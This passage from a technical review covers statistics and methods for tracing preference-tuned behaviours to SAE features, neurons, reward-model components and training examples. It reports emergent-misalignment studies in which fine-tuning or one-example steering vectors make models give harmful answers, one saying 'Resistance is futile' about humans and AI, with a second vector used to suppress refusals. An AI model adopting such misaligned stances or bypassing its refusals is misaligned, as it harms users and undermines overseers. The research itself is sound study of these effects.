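
Suppose that activations have two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. On every prompt in the sample, $x_2$ is 1 and the output equals $x_1$. Both of these functions fit the data perfectly:

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1, \qquad G(x_1,x_2)=x_1+5(x_2-1)$$

Steering that adds 1 to $x_2$ doesn't change the output of $F$ but raises the output of $G$ by 5. Because the two functions agree on every observed prompt, correlations, probes and comparisons of averages can't show which one the model computes. A single backward pass is enough to distinguish them, since the gradient is (1, 0) for $F$ and (1, 5) for $G$.

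Guo and colleagues prove the general version as their Proposition 1. The differences between the observed activations span a space of directions. If an intervention's average edit lies even partly outside that space, we can add a term to the output function that is zero at every observed activation but gives the intervention any first-order effect we choose, positive or negative. The proof assumes that we can't rule out such functions in advance. Requiring the function to be smooth doesn't rule them out, because the added term is linear and adds no curvature.

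A set of $n$ points can vary along at most $n-1$ independent directions. So 35 activations from OLMo 2 7B vary along at most 34 directions in its 4,096-dimensional activation space, and covering all 4,096 dimensions would take at least 4,097 activations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, prompts with the same task, answer and length came in groups of at most eleven, and nearly the whole length of a typical steering edit lay outside the space that a group's activations spanned.

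A backward pass gives the slope in all 4,096 directions at once, including those that never varied in the sample, so the text doesn't need to cover every direction. The slope may differ on the next prompt, though, so it is still necessary to average over prompts. All 2 million scores at a token come from the same gradient and activation, so they provide far fewer than 2 million separate pieces of evidence.

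### What a pair cancels

Suppose a latent's attribution scores have standard deviation $s$ across prompts, both for flattering and for correcting answers, and that the two scores for the same prompt have correlation $r$. The variance of their difference is $s^2+s^2-2rs^2$, so the average difference over $n$ independent pairs has variance

$$\frac{2s^2(1-r)}{n}$$

If the flattering answers came from one set of prompts and the correcting answers from another, $r$ would be 0.

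For example, if $s=1$, $r=0.9$ and $n=35$, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.2/35}$, or 0.076. Without pairing, it is 0.24, and matching the paired figure would take 350 answers of each kind. In general, pairing reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of $1/(1-r)$.

A high correlation is plausible because a neuroscience latent, for example, helps predict any answer about brains. The two scores also share the latent's activation on the prompt, but that alone doesn't make them correlated. If the latent's gradients for the two answers were unrelated and equally often positive and negative, $r$ would be 0 and pairing would have no benefit. No published study seems to report $r$ for the scores of SAE latents.

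In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) asked whether training on insecure code favours misaligned answers from the first step. For each test question, Nadaf estimated how much the first update would raise the log-probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, both for insecure code and for the same code framed as educational. Across 75 groups of test prompts, the estimates for the two conditions had a correlation of 0.99.

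The difference between the conditions was only about 7% as large as the values themselves, but it was clearly distinguishable from zero. The standard error of an unpaired comparison would have been roughly ten times that of the paired one, and more than twice the difference itself. The unpaired values were also hard to interpret, because harmless chat data scored higher than insecure code.

A precisely measured difference can still be unimportant. After 375 training steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the educational version, although the insecure-code models were expected to have the higher rate.

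In a search of 2 million latents, the largest chance score is likely to be about five standard errors, so a latent must score higher than that to stand out. In the illustration, five standard errors is 0.38 with pairing and 1.2 without. A latent with a true difference of 0.6 would therefore stand out with 35 pairs but not with 35 unpaired answers of each kind.

The threshold rises slowly with the size of the dictionary. It is about four standard errors for 20,000 latents, and searching a hundred times as many latents takes only about 1.6 times as many pairs. Small effects require many more pairs. With the same $s$ and $r$, a true difference of 0.5 reaches five standard errors with 20 pairs, but a difference of 0.1 needs 500.

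These figures assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every latent. Real latents are inactive most of the time, so one very high score on a single prompt can put a latent near the top of the list. The threshold should be higher for such latents.

A similar cancellation occurs when DPO updates the model's parameters, because it subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Kensuke Sasaki and Issei Sato compared this difference with the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response alone. In five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, 91–95% of gradient entries were near zero for DPO, against 4–20% for supervised fine-tuning.

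Sasaki and Sato attribute this to the tokens that the two responses share, particularly near the beginning, and expect the effect to weaken or vanish when the responses share no tokens. Part of the gap may also come from scale, because their DPO vector includes the factor $\beta$ and the other vector doesn't. The result supports the idea that a pair isolates a difference, but it concerns parameters, so it doesn't show how many pairs are needed to rank latents.

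### Directions the model already has

If a model already represents flattery as a direction, the examples only have to identify that direction. Picking one latent out of 2 million takes about 21 bits of information, or 21 yes-or-no answers, whereas specifying a new direction takes thousands of numbers.

Nadaf looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described them as cautious. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the model's representation of the speaker. Using twelve pairs of descriptions, Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four unrelated domains, including code and sports. The average overlap between domains was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random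 directions.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But the removal also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so its effect may not be specific to broad misalignment. All these results come from one model.

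Researchers can also find a useful direction by training a steering vector on a single example. In *One shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too*, Dunefsky (2025) trained vectors to make Qwen2.5-Coder-14B write one piece of malicious code. The same vectors made its answers to unrelated questions more harmful. For instance, some answers to a question about humans and AI included "Resistance is futile". Dunefsky had to add a second vector to stop the model from refusing, but the second vector alone caused far less misalignment.

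The original work on emergent misalignment found that fine-tuning needed diverse data, so it is surprising that one example was enough here. Dunefsky suggests that a single vector has too little freedom to learn a narrow task in isolation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a vector can be specific to one text. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, fitted a separate vector to each sentence by maximising the sentence's probability under a frozen GPT-2. Dunefsky instead aimed for a fixed, moderate loss, and the steered model still gave the target code a probability below one in a million. Stopping early may have prevented memorisation, as Dunefsky also suggests.

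The one-example vectors didn't change every answer. At higher strengths, the answers shifted from general misalignment to talk of hacking, which was closer to the training example. Dunefsky tentatively suggests that a weak vector has to fit the context, so only its general content affects the answer, while a strong one overrides the context.

Other studies disagree about how much of emergent misalignment one direction can reproduce. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* averaged the activation differences between misaligned and aligned answers, and steering a chat model with the resulting direction made up to 50% of its answers misaligned. *Emergent misalignment on a budget* extracted vectors from models fine-tuned at a single layer. These vectors only partly reproduced the effect of the fine-tuning, and the researchers doubt that a vector at one layer can capture it.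 *Safety at One Shot* reports a one-example result for the reverse process, in which training on a single safety example was enough to restore the safety of models that fine-tuning had damaged.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If a few examples are enough because they identify something the model already has, different methods should find the same thing. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) tested this for refusal. It compared steering vectors made by averaging activation differences, by training on next-token loss and by training on a preference loss, using 128 training prompts of each kind. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections inside the model that carried their effects overlapped by about 90%. The connections found for one vector could also carry most of another's effect.

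Cheng and colleagues set 85–96% of a steering vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect. The entries that mattered overlapped more than chance would predict between vectors found by different methods, which suggests that the vectors share a small subspace and differ mainly outside it. The study covered only refusal, which is unusually easy to steer.

Noise alone can produce low cosine similarity between vectors that work equally well. Suppose that the true difference between two kinds of text is 10 units long in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and that activations vary by 1 unit in every direction. If we estimate this difference by subtracting the average of 35 texts of one kind from the average of 35 unpaired texts of the other, the error is 0.24 in each direction, or about 15 in total length. Two such estimates from separate samples would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.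 But if the output depends only on the true direction, both would have nearly the full effect, because the error along that direction is only 0.24.

So a few examples can be enough to steer a behaviour but not to identify its cause. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a similar argument with gradients. Adding a direction that has no first-order effect on the output to a steering vector gives another vector that works equally well, so successful steering can't single out one vector. For traits such as politeness, the paper compares averaged differences with the direction along which activations varied most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed little. This is strong evidence only if both vectors clearly changed the trait, because vectors that point in partly opposite directions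 may give the same result when neither has much effect.

Attribution with an SAE avoids part of this problem because the directions come from a fixed list. But the list may not contain the direction the model uses.

### When a few examples mislead

If all 35 prompts are about health, the top latents may matter only for health. Nadaf's controls offer one way to look for such confounds. They include directions for a contrast in style, such as formal against casual writing, and for a contrast in topic, built from the same number of descriptions. Overlap between domains was weak evidence that the reckless-speaker directions were special, because the style directions overlapped more (0.80 against 0.51). A better test measured how much of the space of reckless-speaker directions lay outside the control spaces. About 82% lay outside the style space, and about 90% lay outside the topic space.

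Confounds like these affect steering in practice. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) found that spurious biases could account for a substantial part of a vector's effect, and that the vectors for several concepts failed after reasonable changes to the prompt.

Text from other models can add a confound to every pair. In the Olmo 3 reasoning data, for example, the confound is the difference in style between the large and the small model. Training pairs also differ in how much they shape the model. Sasaki and Sato trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 pairs. The 10% of pairs with the most cumulative DPO weight accounted for 11–12% of the total weight after one epoch, but 44% and 52% after three. After several epochs, a random sample of a few dozen training pairs could therefore miss many of the pairs that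 mattered most.

Sampling both answers in a pair from the model under study avoids differences between writers, but some prompts may yield no pairs. If the model flatters every user who mentions a bereavement, for example, it gives no unflattering answer to compare, and the ranking may miss whatever causes flattery on those prompts.

The choice of example matters most when there is only one. Shi, Yang and Liu (2026), in *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their error measure was 53.0 without steering and 47.8 with a separate vector for each image. A vector trained on one random image and applied to 500 others averaged 51.4, with a spread of 3.1, so the improvement was smaller than the spread. They therefore train on an example where the model's answers vary most between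 right and wrong.

Behaviours with several causes need more data than the simple calculation suggests. Suppose the flattery comes from the agreement latent in 25 of 35 pairs and from a latent for avoiding conflict in the other 10. The second latent has an attribution difference of 0.9 on those 10 pairs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.26. This is below the 0.38 that chance can produce, although the latent explains more than a quarter of the cases.

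For steering, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) replaces the single direction with several, found for example by clustering the activation differences. With only one cluster, this gives the usual average. One could group preference pairs similarly before ranking latents, but each group would then have fewer pairs.

Rankings can be unstable even without confounds. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much attribution scores vary between inputs on simple language tasks. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection between two components typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. For first-order estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 35 inputs has a standard error of 17% of the mean. That is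 precise enough to show that a component matters, but not to rank it reliably against one whose effect is 10% smaller.

Results also depend on the wording and choice of texts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rephrasing inputs can substantially change which components a method selects. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies automatic feature descriptions, reports that average scores can look stable even when the top features from two samples of text overlap barely more than expected by chance.

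### Resampling the pairs

A researcher can check the stability of a ranking without running the model again, by saving every latent's attribution difference for every pair. For 35 pairs and 2 million latents, that is 70 million numbers. The check then has three steps:

1. Draw 35 pairs at random with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the saved differences over this sample and list the top 100 latents.
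3. Repeat this 100 times, and record how much the lists overlap and how often each latent appears.

If several pairs come from the same prompt, it is better to draw whole prompts, because those pairs aren't independent.

Méloux and colleagues ran this kind of check on sets of connections and found an average overlap of 0.56 (shared connections divided by all connections in either set). They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a result stable. Two lists of 100 latents share 89 at an overlap of 0.8, and 72 at 0.56. How often an individual latent appears is also informative, because a given pair is absent from about 36% of the samples, and a latent listed only because of that pair will be missing from about 36% of the lists.

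The saved numbers also give a better estimate of the chance threshold than the five-standard-error rule. For each pair, one flips a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its differences, which amounts to swapping the labels of the two answers. One then recomputes the averages and records the highest score of any latent. Repeating this shows how high the top score can get by chance, without assuming that the scores are normally distributed or that the latents are independent.

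Neither procedure can detect a fault that all the pairs share, such as the flattering answer always being longer than the other. Finding such faults requires different data. For example, one could rank latents on some topics and then ablate them on prompts about other topics, with answers of similar length.

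## What attribution finds inside preference-tuned models

Researchers first looked for the effect of DPO in individual neurons, with toxic language as the test case. More recent studies use SAE features and ordinary preference data, and mostly find features of style and presentation.

### DPO and toxic neurons

Each MLP layer adds $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is neuron $i$'s fixed output vector and $m_i$ is its activation, which depends on the text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that make a model more likely to produce toxic language. They trained a linear probe on about 560,000 labelled comments, then picked the 128 neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. In GPT-2 Medium, many of these neurons promote swear words or insults.

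They then ran DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, GPT-2's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The parameters had hardly changed, and the toxic neurons had the same output vectors but were less active. Small changes across many layers had added up to an offset that moved the residual stream out of the region where these neurons switch on. In Llama 2, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a gate, the gates turned the toxic neurons off. Lee and colleagues could make the models toxic again by reactivating the neurons, so they concluded that DPO bypasses the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

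The toxic neurons became less active, but this may explain only part of the drop in toxicity. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* measured how far each neuron's contribution had moved along the probe's direction and found that switched-off toxic neurons explained only 31.8% of the reduction. DPO had also strengthened signals that point away from toxicity. A related paper, *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*, puts the toxic neurons' share at 4.9%. Both figures describe movement along the probe's direction, which may not match the change in what the model writes.

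Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured the effect on the text itself. They took each untuned model, set chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO, and scored the toxicity of the output:

| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All neurons that moved away from toxicity patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
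| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

In Llama, the toxic neurons account for 0.008 of the 0.255 drop in the score, or 3%. Across the four models, their share ranges from 2.5% to 24%.

The last column covers slightly more than half of all neurons. Yang and colleagues sort them into four groups by whether the output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. (These models' activation functions can output small negative values.) For example, the output becomes less toxic when the activation of a neuron that points toward toxicity falls from 0.10 to 0.08, or when the activation of one that points away from toxicity rises from −0.10 to −0.08. Llama has about 240,000 of these changes, each of them tiny.

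The four groups succeed partly because the selection leaves out every neuron that DPO had moved toward toxicity. That is probably also why patching beats DPO in two of the models. The small effect of the 256 toxic neurons is more informative. Yang and colleagues also edited activations without using anything from the DPO-tuned models. They shifted the activations of the 55% of neurons most aligned with the probe by 1% each in the less toxic direction. This matched or beat DPO on toxicity in all four models, although the text overlapped somewhat less with reference text. Small changes to many neurons are therefore enough to reduce toxicity, whether or not DPO works in exactly this way.

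An effect spread over hundreds of thousands of neurons can still lie along one direction in activation space, which is a reason to study features instead of neurons. The toxicity experiments were also unusually likely to show a single direction. Lee and colleagues used their probe to generate the toxic responses, and Yang and colleagues trained on pairs made the same way. Unlike in ordinary preference pairs, the chosen and rejected responses therefore differed along the probe's direction by design.

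### FSRL: a preference loss that acts through features

Ferrao and colleagues studied ordinary preference data by freezing a model and using a preference loss to change its behaviour only through an SAE. Anything learned from the data must therefore appear as a change in features that already have descriptions. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), although it trains on a fixed set of pairs with the SimPO loss.

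A small adapter reads the activation $a$ at one layer and computes a change $v_i$ for every latent:

$$u = W a + b, \qquad v_i = \text{sign}(u_i)\,\max(|u_i|-\tau_i,\,0), \qquad a' = a + W_{\text{dec}}\,v$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and the thresholds $\tau_i$, while the model and the SAE stay fixed. If three latents have $u = (0.9, -0.5, 0.1)$ and every threshold is 0.2, then $v = (0.7, -0.3, 0)$. The adapter strengthens the first latent, weakens the second and leaves the third unchanged. A penalty on the size of $v$ keeps most changes at zero. The method also stops a latent's total strength from going negative.

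They trained adapters at layer 12 of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The training pairs came from a version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, annotated by the reward model ArmoRM. On average, the adapter changed 95 latents per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger one. The adapter needs this flexibility, because in the 2B model the best constant vector lowered the loss only from 6.99 to 5.39, while the adapter lowered it to 2.58. However, the constant vectors tested were averaged activation differences, and a vector trained on the loss, as in BiPO, might do better.

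A language model then sorted the SAE's features by their descriptions. The "alignment" category covers ethics, safety, honesty, flattery and refusal. The "style" category covers punctuation, lists, headings, length and markers of tone. Ferrao and colleagues switched off the adapter's changes to one category at a time and measured the SimPO loss. They also trained new adapters that could not use style features at all:

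| SimPO loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| Full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| New adapter without style features | 3.90 | 2.62 |

In the 2B model, switching off the style features undoes 58% of the adapter's improvement, while switching off the alignment features undoes 1%. In the 9B model, the figures are 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues prefer to divide the increase in loss from switching off each category by the number of features in it. By this measure, the average style feature is about 37 times as important as the average alignment feature in the 2B model and five to six times as important in the 9B model. But the adapter uses only a few dozen features per token, so these averages include thousands of features it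 seldom uses and partly reflect how often it uses each category.

The last row of the table shows that the 9B adapter relied on style features but did not need them. When trained without them from the start, it used other features to reach a loss almost as low. The 2B model had no equally good substitutes.

Both adapters also damaged the models badly. In the 9B model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 76% to zero. Some of the smaller model's answers ran words together without spaces. The SimPO loss doesn't prevent this, because it compares the probabilities of responses in the dataset and doesn't evaluate text the model generates. A 9B model with all its parameters tuned on SimPO still scored 78% on the maths problems, so the adapter must have lowered the loss in a way that full tuning did not. FSRL is therefore better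 evidence of what a preference loss can reward than of what ordinary tuning changes.

Without style features, the 9B adapter's win rate recovered to 5.6% and its maths accuracy to 19%. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the 2B model but only from 62.1 to 62.8 in the 9B model. Pushing style features too hard evidently caused part of the damage, but most of it had other causes.

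### DSPA: from prompt features to response features

*DSPA* (2026) edits SAE features without training an adapter. It describes the prompt with an SAE at an early or middle layer, and edits the response with an SAE at a later one. For each prompt $x$, the gate $g_i(x)$ is 1 if prompt feature $i$ is active on an unusually large share of the tokens, and 0 otherwise. For each response $y$, the density $\rho_j(y)$ is the share of tokens on which response feature $j$ is active. With $N$ preference pairs, the link between the two features is

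$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(x_k)\,\big[\rho_j(\text{chosen}_k)-\rho_j(\text{rejected}_k)\big]$$

Suppose feature $i$ stands for medical questions and feature $j$ for filler phrases, and two of four prompts are medical. For the first medical prompt, filler is active on 2% of tokens in the chosen response and 12% in the rejected one. For the second, it is active on 4% and 10%. The entry is then (−0.10 − 0.06)/4 = −0.04, so the method will tend to suppress filler when someone asks a medical question.

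For a new prompt, the method takes the 32 most frequent prompt features, adds up their rows of $A$, and selects the 16 response features with the lowest totals. Whenever these features are active, it reduces their activations, but never below zero. Strengthening the features with the highest totals worked less well on its own.

The method was compared with DPO on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o grades answers to open-ended questions, using either all of UltraFeedback (61,000 prompts) or 250 pairs:

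| Model | Starting model | DSPA, all data | DPO, all data | DSPA, 250 pairs | DPO, 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.36 | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.39 | 5.02 | 5.05 | 4.82 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 4.86 | 5.52 | 4.69 | 4.34 |

With 250 pairs, the two larger models keep more than two-thirds of the gain they get from all the data, while the 2B model keeps almost none of its gain. *DSPA* reports that the 2B model's score stays stable when the data shrink further to 100 pairs, but little of the gain was left by then. The comparison may also favour the method somewhat, because the DPO runs had only limited tuning. Even with all the data, the method lowered Gemma-2-9B's AlpacaEval score from 21.1 to 20.0.

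An audit of the map for Gemma-2-9B shows which features it edits. For each response feature, the researchers added up the links from all prompt features, then took the 50 highest and 50 lowest totals. GPT-5 mini described these features and sorted them into categories:

| Category | 50 features to weaken | 50 features to strengthen | 50 random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse (managing the conversation) | 34 | 28 | 15 |
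| Grammatical | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Content | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Structure | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Typical discourse features represent filler phrases, polite openings and requests for clarification. Only one feature directly concerns safety, representing questions or statements about illegal or harmful activities. It has the second-strongest total among the features to weaken, so counting features understates its role.

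The totals favour features that differ in the same way across many kinds of prompt, so a feature for medical caution might be left off the list even if it matters a great deal for medical questions. The map also records activation differences, not causal effects. The MT-Bench scores show that editing the selected features together can improve answers, but they don't show which features are responsible.

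### Refusal after different kinds of post-training

Researchers can learn little from a general preference dataset about how tuning implements one particular behaviour. To study refusal, Nguyen and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B using three methods: ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that first reason about whether a request is safe, and the preference method ORPO. They then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts, and counted a component's effect as positive if the component promoted refusal.

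In Llama, the same attention head in layer 30 works against refusal after all three kinds of training, but its effect is −0.33 after SFT, −0.20 after reasoning SFT and −0.15 after ORPO. Reasoning SFT makes the MLP in layer 31 dominant, with an effect of +0.90, while ORPO spreads the effect over several MLPs. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO produce an even pattern, in which every measured component has an effect between +0.24 and +0.47, while reasoning SFT produces an uneven one. In Qwen, MLPs matter most after all three kinds of training.

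The preference loss seems to change refusal less than training on reasoning does. In all three models, the refusal directions after SFT and after ORPO are more similar to each other than either is to the direction after reasoning SFT. The content of the training responses may therefore matter more here than whether training compares them in pairs.

However, SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from the safety dataset alone, because it needs preference pairs. This could account for some of the differences between SFT and ORPO. The rankings of components are also uncertain. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts, the rank correlation for ORPO was 0.63 in Llama and 0.39 in Gemma. The low figure for Gemma is unsurprising, since the order of components changes easily when their effects are nearly equal.

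An even spread also makes refusal harder to adjust through a single component. The ORPO version of Gemma refused 31% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Steering whole layers away from refusal lowered this to 20%, but steering one attention head did not help.

### Reward models

It should be easier to see what preference data teach in a reward model, which turns a whole response into one number. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, made this number a weighted sum of SAE features. They cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer and attach an SAE encoder there. Training on preference pairs then sets a weight $w_i$ for each latent and adjusts the layers below, while the encoder stays fixed. With $z_i$ as a latent's strength on the last token, the reward is $r=\sum_i w_i z_i$, and the difference in reward within a pair is

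$$r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[z_i(\text{chosen})-z_i(\text{rejected})\big]$$

Each term is a feature's exact share of the preference, so attribution requires no gradient. However, the attribution doesn't explain how the text led to each $z_i$. The weights can also be used to control rewards. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights of some safety features, rewards shifted on the targeted data and barely changed elsewhere.

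The SAE was trained only on the last token of each sentence, so that its features would represent the meaning of a whole sentence instead of single words. GPT-4o described one of the features that raise the reward as calculation and programming, and another as ethical concerns such as privacy and respect. These examples show that a reward model can use such features, but because they were selected, they don't show whether the features affect the reward more than style does.

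Most reward models have no built-in SAE. For these, *reward-lens* splits the final activation into the parts written by each attention and MLP layer and takes the dot product of each part with the reward vector $w$. These direct contributions add up to the reward, apart from a constant. In two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in each of three categories.

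The library can also patch a layer's output from the rejected response into the model's run on the chosen one and measure how the reward changes. These patching effects did not match the direct contributions, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one pair of responses in Skywork, the last MLP had the largest direct contribution, 5.6, but almost no effect when patched, while the first MLP had a patching effect of 30.3.

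*reward-lens* explains the gap between direct contributions and patching effects by redundancy, because other paths can make up for a late layer but not for an early one. That may be part of the explanation, but the two quantities also measure different things. A direct contribution leaves out the effects a layer has through later layers, which are nearly all of an early layer's effects. Patching the first MLP largely swaps in information about the words of the other response, so a big effect is expected. The gradient in a first-order estimate also follows the indirect paths, so this result is not evidence against the attribution difference. The result also rests on only three pairs per model, because patching every layer takes about half an hour per pair.

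The library can rank SAE latents by their alignment with $w$, but that experiment is still a proposal. The library does include a test with six concept directions, each extracted from contrasting texts. Adding any of them raised Skywork's reward, including both "confidence" (by 0.77 per unit) and "hedging" (by 0.71). These two should have opposite effects if they represent only what their names suggest, so both probably also capture some other property of the texts.

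### Style: the data, the SAE or the labels?

FSRL and DSPA both suggest that general preference data mainly affect features related to presentation. Formatting features are prominent in FSRL, while DSPA found few structural features and many conversational ones. Part of this difference comes from labelling, because FSRL's style category includes markers of tone, which DSPA might count as discourse.

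The simplest explanation for the shared finding is that chosen responses in the preference data may usually be better formatted or more smoothly worded. The toxicity studies are consistent with this, since their preference pairs differed in toxicity and the changes inside the model also related to toxicity. FSRL's annotations came from ArmoRM, which preferred answers with more formatting in a *reward-lens* test, while Skywork preferred plainer ones. That test used only two pairs, so it is weak evidence. A better check is to look for such concepts in the preference data itself, without a tuned model.

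The SAE could also bias the result. Most SAEs learn to reconstruct activations token by token. Commas and list markers are frequent and appear at particular tokens, whereas honesty is a property of a whole answer and may have no latent of its own. Preference training that can act only through latents will then rely on the ones available. The ethics and calculation features that Zhang and colleagues found with sentence-level training fit this explanation, although their preference data was also different. But a shortage of alignment features can't fully explain the result. FSRL's dictionary for the 9B model has 2,920 features labelled as alignment and 1,889 labelled as style, yet switching off the style features did more damage.

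The labels are the weakest part of the experiment. Ferrao and colleagues checked 300 descriptions by hand for each category and model. For the 9B model, the automatic labeller found only 23 of 67 style features, and 24 of the 51 features it labelled as alignment were not alignment features. Even if every wrongly included feature had no effect, a style feature would still matter about three times as much as an alignment feature in this model, and 22 times as much in the smaller one. The experiment probably understates the role of style because the labeller missed style features, so labelling errors of this kind don't account for the finding.

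A more serious problem is that a label describes the text on which a feature is normally active, but the FSRL adapter can switch a feature on anywhere. The feature it pushed hardest in answers about Broadway actors, the names of US states and 1920s music was labelled "legal terminology", which doesn't describe what the feature did there. The same may be true of features labelled as punctuation or honesty. DSPA only edits features that are already active, so their labels are more likely to apply, but nobody has systematically checked them.

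The broad finding therefore probably comes from the data, since chosen and rejected responses in a general dataset differ largely in how they are written. The claim that formatting matters more than honesty is less secure, because it depends on the SAE and on labels that were never tested against the features' effects. One could separate these explanations by rewriting the responses so that each pair matches in length, layout and tone, and then training the same adapter again. If the data are responsible, the style features should lose most of their effect. If they keep it, the SAE or the labels are the more likely cause.

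## Tracing a behaviour to training examples with gradients

Influence functions use a single trained model to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. Like feature attribution, they multiply gradients, but they use gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and sometimes its activations too.

### The influence function

Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

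$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

The best parameters shift slightly. At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z)=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Let $\phi$ be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a flattering answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z$ on the behaviour is

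$$I(z)=\frac{d\phi}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$ removes the example, so the predicted change in $\phi$ is $-I(z)/n$. A positive influence means that training on the example raised $\phi$.

The estimate can be close to the true change, as an example with one parameter shows. If we fit a single number $\theta$ to ten numbers whose average is 5, using the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, the best $\theta$ is the average and the Hessian is 1. For the example $z=14$, the gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so its influence on $\theta$ is 9 and removing it should lower $\theta$ by 9/10 = 0.9. Removing it actually lowers the average by 1, from 5 to 4.

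The inverse Hessian matters when there are many parameters. Suppose there are two, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and $\phi$ rises equally fast along both. One example pushes only the first parameter, and another pushes only the second, equally hard. A plain dot product of gradients gives both examples a score of 1. With the inverse Hessian, the scores are 0.1 and 10, because the second parameter can move much further than the first before the loss on the rest of the data rises by the same amount.

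The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern networks violate both assumptions. The DPO loss may not have a minimum at all, because if the model can rank every pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow. Training then stops after a set number of steps.

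### EK-FAC and LESS

The Hessian $H$ of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which makes it too large to store or invert. According to *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), Koh and Liang used the conjugate gradient method in 2017 to compute the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient step by step, without writing out the matrix. Roger Grosse and colleagues later scaled influence functions to large language models with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

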